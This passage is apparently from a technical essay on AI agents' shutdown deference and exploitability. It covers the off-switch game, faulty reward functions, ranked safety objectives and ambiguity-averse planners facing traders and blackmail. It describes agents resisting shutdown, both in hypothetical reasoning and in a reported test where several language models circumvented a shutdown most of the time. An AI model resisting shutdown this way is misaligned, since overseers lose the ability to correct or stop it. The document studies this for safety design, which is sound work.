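### Once the agent has learned enough

As an agent learns what people want, it becomes less likely to be wrong. When *p* reaches 0.99, it defers only to someone who errs less than 1 percent of the time. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, a page from an online reference on AI alignment, argues that an agent that has learned everything it can has no reason left to defer, and that an agent that foresees this may resist shutdown from the start.

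Suppose the agent has narrowed its true goal down to two equally likely candidates. A compromise would score 4 under either one. If the agent shuts down, people will pursue the right goal themselves and score 7, so shutting down is better than the compromise. But the agent could also prevent the shutdown, watch people until it knows which goal is right, and then score 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their game leaves out this option, since the person's decision is the only source of information about *U*.

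Convincing the agent that watching people is uninformative wouldn't help. According to Arbital, the agent defers only because it believes that people's behavior reflects the true goal, and if it does, the agent can learn the goal by watching them.

An agent that is uncertain about its goals may stop deferring to people once it settles on one. A forum post on updated deference disputes that this is a strong objection to making agents uncertain. A comment on the post identifies the real disagreement as whether the learning process would end at the right goal. An agent that stops deferring does no harm if it has learned the right goal, but otherwise uncertainty protects people only until the agent settles on the wrong one. Arbital's *Corrigibility* gives an example of an agent that learns the wrong goal. It wants to make people happy and has narrowed the options down to giving everyone an opiate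 or a stimulant. When people resist the opiate, it switches to the stimulant, but it still won't let anyone turn it off.

A scenario set can make deference last longer. In the second case above, the averaging planner defers only while the scenario with *p* = 0.4 has a weight above 10 percent. The worst-case planner defers as long as that scenario is in the set, however unlikely it has become. But if the planner drops improbable scenarios, as several of the earlier designs do, it stops deferring once it drops this one.

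### When the agent's reward function is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) examines agents with programming errors in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game. In one example, an agent chooses between a safe path worth 1 and a risky path that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. One agent in ten has a sign error in its reward function and thinks the risky path is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so nothing the person says gives it a reason to change course, and it ignores even a shutdown command. The error coincides with the −50 outcome one time in twenty, which lowers the average score by 2.5 points, more than the maximum score of 2.

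Carey then tries several repairs:

- Programmers can hard-code the agent to obey the shutdown command. The person can then earn 0.9 on average, unless the faulty agent finds a route around the point where the command works.
- They can also pay the agent 100 points for shutting down. The faulty agent then shuts down, but so does a correct one, and nobody gets any work out of either.
- They can instead pay it exactly what it would have expected to earn by continuing once it had reached the switch. If avoiding the switch costs 0.01 points, the agent accepts shutdown. If avoiding it gains 0.01, the agent goes around.

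A set of reward functions would help if it included the correct one, but so would averaging over the same functions. Suppose the agent gave the correct function a probability of only 10 percent and assumed that people give a random order 1 percent of the time. An order to take the safe path would make almost no sense under the faulty function, so it would raise the probability of the −50 outcome from 5 to about 91 percent, and the averaging planner would obey. A worst-case planner with both functions in its set would take the safe path without an order. Neither planner would obey if the correct function were missing, which is the situation shutdown commands are meant for. Carey recommends relying on something weaker than a correct prior, such as one small module that programmers have verified.

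### If shutting down might be disastrous

So far, stopping has been harmless. Suppose instead that the storage agent is halfway through a transfer when an administrator orders it to stop. In one scenario she is right to stop it, so continuing loses 10 points and stopping loses nothing. In the other, she doesn't know that a half-finished transfer will corrupt the payroll records, so continuing gains 10 points and stopping loses 100.

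An averaging planner obeys unless the payroll scenario has a probability above 1 in 12. A worst-case planner continues even if that probability is one in a million, because the lowest payoff is −10 for continuing and −100 for stopping. Minimax regret leads to the same choice. A scenario in which shutdown is disastrous can therefore make a worst-case planner resist, provided that the administrator doesn't know about the disaster, since she wouldn't give the order if she did.

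The worst-case planner reverses its choice if its set also includes an equally far-fetched scenario in which continuing loses 200 points. This is a bad design, because whether the off switch works would then depend on which disasters someone happened to think of.

It is safer to design the system so that stopping it does no harm. Benavoli and colleagues compare this to an airplane's autopilot, which people can shut off because a qualified pilot is there to take over. A storage system could keep the original files until each transfer is complete. The designer would then have evidence for removing the payroll scenario from the set.

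### Building deference in

In the designs above, the agent defers because it calculates that deferring will turn out well. Other designs make the agent value obedience for its own sake. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a change that designers could make to any goal, whereas the off-switch game requires an agent that already tries to serve a person.

A fixed bonus for obeying a shutdown instruction isn't enough if the agent's remaining work is worth more than the bonus. With a bonus of 1,000 points, a storage agent that could earn 100 from each of eleven more folders would keep working. Benavoli and colleagues instead rank the shutdown instruction strictly above the task, so that no amount of work can outweigh it. The agent's preference also has to depend on the instruction, or the agent would try to shut itself down without being told. If the training data don't record whether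 the person wanted a shutdown, the agent learns to prefer whichever outcome is more common.

Strict rankings have trouble with small probabilities. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot that ranked "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive at all, because driving carries a small risk of killing someone. Similarly, an agent might do nothing but guard its shutdown switch if even a tiny improvement in the switch's reliability outranked all other work.

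Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a proposal from 2025 with a workshop version in 2026, ranks five objectives:

1. Wait for a person's approval.
2. Leave the off switch as usable as it would have been if the agent had done nothing.
3. Say only what is true.
4. Avoid changes that close off other options.
5. Do the task.

Each objective has a score and a weight, and the gaps between the weights keep the task from outweighing the safety objectives. For example, if task scores run from −1 to 1, the weights could be 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. Waiting then scores 20 points more than acting without approval. Lying, causing side effects and doing the task better could together gain at most 19 points.

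This design has a big advantage for an agent that plans against scenarios, because the first objective rewards waiting itself, regardless of the consequences. Waiting scores the same in every scenario, including those with an unreliable administrator or corrupted payroll records, so an averaging planner and a worst-case planner both wait.

The disadvantage is that the agent waits for approval of every action, so a thousand folders require a thousand approvals. Nayebi's proof that people benefit also assumes that the person always shuts the agent down when the action looks worse than stopping, and that stopping isn't harmful on average. Someone who has already approved hundreds of folders that day may not be careful enough to meet the first assumption.

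Nayebi extends the single-step result to agents that act over many steps and have learned their objectives imperfectly, but the extension applies to very few cases. Its conditions can all hold together only if the discount factor is below 0.1, whereas the planners discussed earlier mostly used 0.9 or 0.99. Its bound on the chance of failure also multiplies the agent's errors by more than a billion after ten steps. The single-step result has neither of these problems.

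The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed an agent with no preference between running for a longer or a shorter time, which would have no reason to resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained such agents in small grid worlds. The agents learned to choose short and long games about equally often, and to collect nearly as many coins as each length allowed. Thorstad objects that they give up the extra coins in a longer game about half the time, however many there are. A storage agent like this might abandon a week-long job on the first night, though nobody had asked it to stop.

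Thorstad also doubts that such sacrifices are necessary, because a request to shut down is evidence that something may be badly wrong, and an agent that cares about people would take that seriously. This is the same reasoning as in the off-switch game, so it works only if the agent trusts the person's judgment more than its own.

### Giving the order

The most direct test is to tell an agent to stop and see what it does. Thorstad reports such a test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 got around the shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. When the user's message told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but was still 72 percent for Grok 4. Stronger wording reduced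 Grok 4's rate to 2 percent. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that explaining how to comply eliminated resistance in the three models they tested.

These models are now old, and little in the task indicated that stopping mattered. The large effect of wording suggests that some of the resistance came from confusion about which instruction took priority. A company should therefore test its agent with the exact words its administrators would use.

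It should also change one thing at a time. The records could show in some trials that administrators have often been wrong, in others that the agent has often been wrong, and in others that stopping halfway damages files. If the agent disobeys only when the administrators have a bad record, adding scenarios that question its own judgment may help. If it disobeys only when stopping does damage, the company should fix the transfer process first. Some trials should also leave a way around the switch, since an agent that obeys every order it receives may still prevent orders from reaching it.

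## Testing whether others can exploit the agent

People other than administrators can also influence an agent. A trader who knows how it decides can offer it a series of deals, an employee can plant a false warning, and an opponent in a game can predict its next move. Worst-case planning makes an agent more vulnerable to some of these people and less so to others.

### Paying to end up where it started

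Ellsberg's urn holds thirty red balls and sixty that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Suppose a ticket pays 90 points if the drawn ball matches a color on the ticket. A worst-case planner values a black-or-yellow ticket at 60 points, because sixty of the ninety balls win whatever the proportions. It values a red-or-yellow ticket at 30, because there may be no yellow balls.

Someone draws a ball, hides it, and gives the agent a red-or-yellow ticket. A trader offers to swap it for a black-or-yellow ticket for a fee of 10 points, and the agent accepts. The trader then looks at the ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it is, either ticket would have won, so the agent has lost 10 points with no benefit.

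If the ball isn't yellow, the agent updates each distribution in its set separately by Bayes' rule. The chance of red is now between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3. The red-or-yellow ticket is therefore worth 30 and the black-or-yellow ticket 0, so the agent pays another 10 points to swap back. It now has its original ticket and 20 fewer points. It would have rejected these trades if they had been offered together, since keeping the original ticket is better whatever the ball's color.

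This can't happen to an averaging planner. Yellow wins on both tickets, so its choice depends only on whether it thinks red or black is more likely, and learning that the ball isn't yellow doesn't change that.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) use examples like this in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* to argue that the usual choices with Ellsberg's urn aren't rational. Their test is whether people would be embarrassed by their choices once someone explained the consequences. The lost points are reason enough for a designer to worry, whether or not the choices would embarrass anyone.

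### Refusing a sure gain

An agent can also lose out by turning deals down. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, describes two bets on a claim such as "it will rain tomorrow". Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. The agent knows that it will be offered A and then, immediately after, B. Taking both earns $5 whether or not it rains.

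Suppose the agent's probability of rain runs from 10 to 80 percent. The expected value of A then runs from −$5 to $12.50, and the expected value of B from −$7.50 to $10. A worst-case planner that considers each bet alone rejects both. Rules that leave the choice open, such as E-admissibility, also permit the agent to reject both. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational agent must have precise probabilities.

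That conclusion went too far, as Elga partly concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). A worst-case planner that looks ahead knows that if it takes A, it will also take B, because the two together guarantee $5. If it rejects A, it will also reject B and earn nothing, so it takes both.

Looking ahead also protects the agent from the ticket trader. It foresees that it would pay to swap back, so it refuses the first swap. But now it will pay to avoid hearing about the ball. Suppose it holds the black-or-yellow ticket and could exchange it for free after the announcement. It expects to make the exchange if the ball isn't yellow, which lowers the value of its position from 60 points to 30. It would therefore pay up to 30 points to prevent the announcement, and the trader can collect them by threatening to make it.

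In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi replies that such an agent pays to stop itself from switching later, not because it dislikes information. As with the unknown administrator, an agent that could bind itself to a plan would have no reason to avoid the news. In one of his examples, rescaled to 90-point prizes, news raises the best guaranteed result from 30 to 60 for an agent that can bind itself, but leaves it at 30 for one that can't.

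He argues that a theory can do any two of three things: allow every kind of attitude to ambiguity, make choices depend only on what can still happen, and ensure that the agent carries out its plans. He gives up the third. His explanation of the payment seems right, but the agent still pays the trader. The explanation does suggest a remedy, which is to bind the agent to its plan. A designer can do this to a program far more easily than people can do it to themselves.

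### Changing how the agent updates

Other remedies change the set of distributions or how the agent updates it. Here is what the tickets are worth to a worst-case planner before and after it learns that the ball isn't yellow.

| Method | Red-or-yellow, before | Black-or-yellow, before | Red-or-yellow, after | Black-or-yellow, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update each distribution separately | 30 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
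| Make the set rectangular first | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Discard distributions that upset the plan | 30 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Infra-Bayesian update | 30 | 60 | 30 | 60 |

Epstein and Schneider (2002) prove in *Recursive Multiple-Priors* that, under their axioms, a worst-case planner carries out its earlier plans only if its set is rectangular. This is the same property that lets a planner calculate each step separately. For the urn, a rectangular set must combine every possible chance of yellow with every possible chance of red among the other balls. One combination, with no yellow balls and all the others red, is an urn full of red balls. The agent therefore values the black-or-yellow ticket at zero from the start and never swaps.

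This makes the agent consistent, but the agent has given up the one thing it knew for certain, that thirty of the ninety balls are red. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that their method reverses the usual preference between bets on the urn. They think the method is better suited to finance and macroeconomics, where people are often unsure about the next step in a process.

The set also has to suit the particular announcement the trader will make. If the trader were going to announce whether the ball was red, the original set would already be rectangular. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice shouldn't work only for convenient announcements. This matters to a designer because a trader who can choose what to announce may choose something the set wasn't built for.

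Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff keep the original set but discard the distributions that would make the agent abandon its plan. In the urn example, those are the distributions that give black a probability below 1/6. Both tickets are then worth 30 after the announcement, so the agent won't pay to swap.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that this makes beliefs depend on plans, and give an example with a sunk cost. Suppose the agent will bet on red or black if it learns that the ball isn't yellow, and can pay in advance to win on yellow as well. If this costs 27 points, the agent pays and plans to bet on black, which guarantees 60 − 27 = 33. If it costs 33, the agent doesn't pay and plans to bet on red, which guarantees 30. So when the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, whether it bets on black or red depends on a price it can no longer change.

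Siniscalchi considers the sunk cost a distraction, since the price only determines which plan was best, but he raises a similar objection. In a version of the urn with at most thirty black balls, the same announcement can leave the agent with a single distribution if yellow would have won a prize, and with a range of distributions if it wouldn't have. The agent's uncertainty about the ball then depends on a prize it can no longer win.

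### The infra-Bayesian update

The infra-Bayesian update also keeps the agent to its plan, but it does so by remembering what the agent would have earned in the cases that the news ruled out. Each member of the set has a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset *b*. As Aryal and colleagues explain, the value of a payoff *f* under that member is λ × E_μ(*f*) + *b*. When the agent learns that an event *L* has occurred, the member changes from

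(λμ, *b*) to (λμ*L*, *b* + λμ((1 − *L*)*g*)),

where *L* is 1 in the cases that remain possible and 0 elsewhere, and *g* is what the agent would have earned in each case. The update keeps the probabilities of the remaining cases as they were and adds the average payoff from the others to the offset.

In the urn, let *q* be the chance of black under one member of the set, so that the chance of yellow is 2/3 − *q*. Yellow would have paid 90, so learning that the ball isn't yellow adds 60 − 90*q* to the offset. The two tickets are now worth

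black-or-yellow: 90*q* + 60 − 90*q* = 60

red-or-yellow: 30 + 60 − 90*q* = 90 − 90*q*, which is 30 at its lowest.

The agent keeps the black-or-yellow ticket. (A final rescaling doesn't change the ranking.)

If yellow would have paid nothing, the offset would be zero. A bet on red would then be worth 30 and a bet on black 0, so the agent would choose red. Its choice therefore still depends on a prize it can no longer win.

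Elga objects to this kind of dependence in agents that stick to plans. An agent that cares only about money has the same amounts at stake in both cases, so he sees no reason for it to choose differently. He thinks a bare rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors. This is a serious objection to a theory of rationality but a weaker one to a design, because the designer chooses the method before anyone draws a ball and can see that one method loses 20 points to a trader and another doesn't.

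The practical drawback is that the agent needs a reliable record of what it would have earned in situations that never arose. Such a record is easy to keep for an urn but hard to keep for a company's file servers, and someone who could alter it could alter the agent's choices. None of the experiments by Aryal and colleagues included a trader. A designer could add one, run the ticket trades several hundred times with different announcements, and count the points the agent loses.

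### Steering the agent with a scenario

Someone can also exploit an agent by influencing which scenarios it considers. The examples here follow from the decision rules and aren't experimental results.

Suppose the sender of a message threatens to destroy a backup worth 1,000 points unless the storage agent hands over server time worth 50. Refusing loses 1,000 points if the threat is real and nothing if it is a bluff, while complying loses 50 either way. An averaging planner complies only if it thinks the threat has more than a 5 percent chance of being real. A worst-case planner complies whenever its set includes a scenario where the threat is real. So does a planner that minimizes its largest regret, because that regret is 950 for refusing and 50 for complying. The sender can repeat the demand, so an agent that complies may lose 50 points each time.

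Averaging only partly protects the agent. If the agent gives every threat at least a 0.1 percent chance, someone can get the same 50 points by threatening a loss of more than 50,000.

Adding scenarios to the set can make the worst-case planner refuse to pay. If the set includes a scenario in which the sender takes the payment and destroys the backup anyway, the worst case is −1,050 for paying and −1,000 for refusing. Refusing is the right choice, but the planner's reason for it is poor because it depends on whether the agent happened to think of a dishonest blackmailer.

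The agent's reputation may also affect whether anyone threatens it. Suppose a blackmailer predicts whether the agent will pay, threatens it only if he expects payment, and always carries out the threat if the agent refuses. If his predictions are right with probability *a*, an agent that always pays loses 50*a* points on average, and one that always refuses loses 1,000(1 − *a*). Refusing is better only if he is right more than about 95 percent of the time.

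Aryal and colleagues tested this kind of reasoning on Newcomb's problem. One box always contains $1, and a predictor puts $10 in a second box if it predicts that the agent will take only that one. Their agent evaluated whole policies and took only the second box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55 percent, which is optimal. But the agent was given the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, and a storage agent won't be told how well a blackmailer can predict it.

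A false report is subtler than a threat. Suppose 1 percent of folders are under legal hold and the rest can be deleted. Half of the folders under hold have "litigation" in their names, and so do 0.5 percent of the rest. A folder with "litigation" in its name then has about a 50 percent chance of being under hold. Once employees learn that the word protects their film collections, they add it to the names of 10 percent of the folders not under hold, and the chance falls to 4.8 percent.

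An averaging planner that keeps track of these rates goes back to deleting, because archiving breaks even only when the chance of a legal hold reaches 5 percent. A worst-case planner that considers every scenario above 2 percent still asks a person about each folder. The averaging planner isn't clearly better, since about one in twenty-one of the folders it deletes is under legal hold. But an easy trick keeps working on the worst-case planner long after the name has stopped being good evidence.

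Someone can also plant doubt about a person. In the earlier example with equal gains and losses, deferring to an administrator who errs 5 percent of the time is worth 7.5 points and acting is worth 6. Suppose an employee wants the agent to ignore the administrator and plants evidence that she errs 30 percent of the time. If that were true, deferring would be worth only 5 points. An averaging planner ignores her only if it gives this claim a weight above 60 percent, while a worst-case planner ignores her as soon as it adds the claim to its set of scenarios.

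### Controlling what enters the set

A designer can make these attacks harder in several ways, each with a weakness:

- The agent can require evidence before it admits a scenario, and discount evidence that is easy to fake. But people can fake reassuring evidence too. Since a long period without activity makes a legal hold look less likely, someone who wants the agent to destroy evidence could simply leave the folder alone until the scenario drops out of the set.
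- The designer can restrict who may add certain scenarios. If only the legal department's list can create a legal hold, neither a folder's name nor an anonymous message will have any effect. The agent would also ignore a true warning from someone outside the department.
- The designer can limit how much weight the worst case gets. Suppose the agent puts 95 percent of its weight on the posterior and 5 percent on the worst case, as in the earlier infra-Bayesian example, so that it archives the folder. A planted scenario in which both deleting and archiving go wrong would have to threaten a loss of about 977 points before the agent asked a person. However, a planted loss of only 309 points would make archiving look worse than deleting, so the false warning would lead the agent to delete the folder.
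- The agent can record where each scenario came from. If removing one scenario changes the decision, a person can then check who supplied it and whether they benefit from the result.

The closest experimental evidence is the maximin training by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, in which an adversary's choice of mazes kept the mouse from learning much. That adversary could choose almost any maze, so a designer can't use the result to estimate how much harm someone could do with a few false reports. To find out, a company could give testers a fixed number of messages and measure how many points a worst-case planner and an averaging planner each lose when working on the same folders.

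### When there really is an opponent

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also attribute the usual choices with Ellsberg's urn to suspicion of whoever offers the bet. They think this habit makes sense against a real opponent, who may influence the odds, but is a mistake with an urn whose contents nobody can change. Siniscalchi doubts that a misapplied habit can explain the results of so many experiments across different countries and age groups. Whoever is right, a designer should ask whether anyone can influence the odds the agent faces.

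Worst-case planning works best in a zero-sum game, where whatever one player gains the other loses. A player's security value is the highest average result they can guarantee against every opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the security value is 0. A player can guarantee it by choosing at random, with each move equally likely. Even an opponent who knows this strategy can't do better than break even on average.

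An averaging planner with a wrong model can do much worse. Suppose it models its opponent as choosing each move with some fixed probability, starts by treating the three moves as equally likely, and plays rock when it is indifferent. An opponent who knows this plays paper and wins. The agent now assigns paper the highest probability and plays scissors, so the opponent plays rock. The opponent has then played rock and paper once each, which makes paper the agent's best choice, so the opponent plays scissors.

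The counts are now equal again and the cycle repeats. The agent loses every round, yet after every third round the opponent has played each move equally often, so the agent expects to break even. It never learns why it doesn't, because none of its models allows for an opponent who predicts its moves. A better model or randomizing would help, but an averaging planner that believes its model has no reason to randomize.

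The security strategy has a drawback too, because it never exploits a weak opponent. Suppose an opponent really does play rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper earns 0.25 points per round on average, while the security strategy still earns 0. But always playing paper loses 1 point per round if the opponent switches to scissors.

In 2007 Michael Johanson and other computer poker researchers proposed a compromise called a restricted Nash response. The agent assumes that its opponent follows the predicted strategy with probability *p* and otherwise plays whatever hurts the agent most. It then finds its best strategy against that mixture. For the opponent who favors rock, that strategy depends on *p* as follows.

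| *p* | Agent's strategy | Average if the prediction is right | Worst average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| From 2/3 to 8/9 | Paper two thirds of the time, rock one third | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |

The middle strategy gets two thirds of the possible gain for a third of the possible loss. This is the same idea as putting most of the weight on a posterior and the rest on the worst case, and has the same difficulty because somebody has to choose *p*.

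Outside zero-sum games, the guarantee still holds but may be of little use, because the other party isn't trying to hurt the agent. Suppose two storage agents each earn 10 points if they move their files to the same one of two servers and nothing if they choose different ones. Either agent can instead work alone and earn 6. Choosing a server at random guarantees an average of only 5, so a worst-case planner works alone. It earns 4 points less than it would have by coordinating, even though the other agent would have agreed on a server.

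A company can measure how exploitable its agent is by freezing a copy and training an opponent to beat it. The opponent's winnings show only the least that someone could take, since a better opponent may exist. The company should also repeat the test with a newly trained opponent after each change to the agent. The old opponent may fail only because it learned to beat the previous version.
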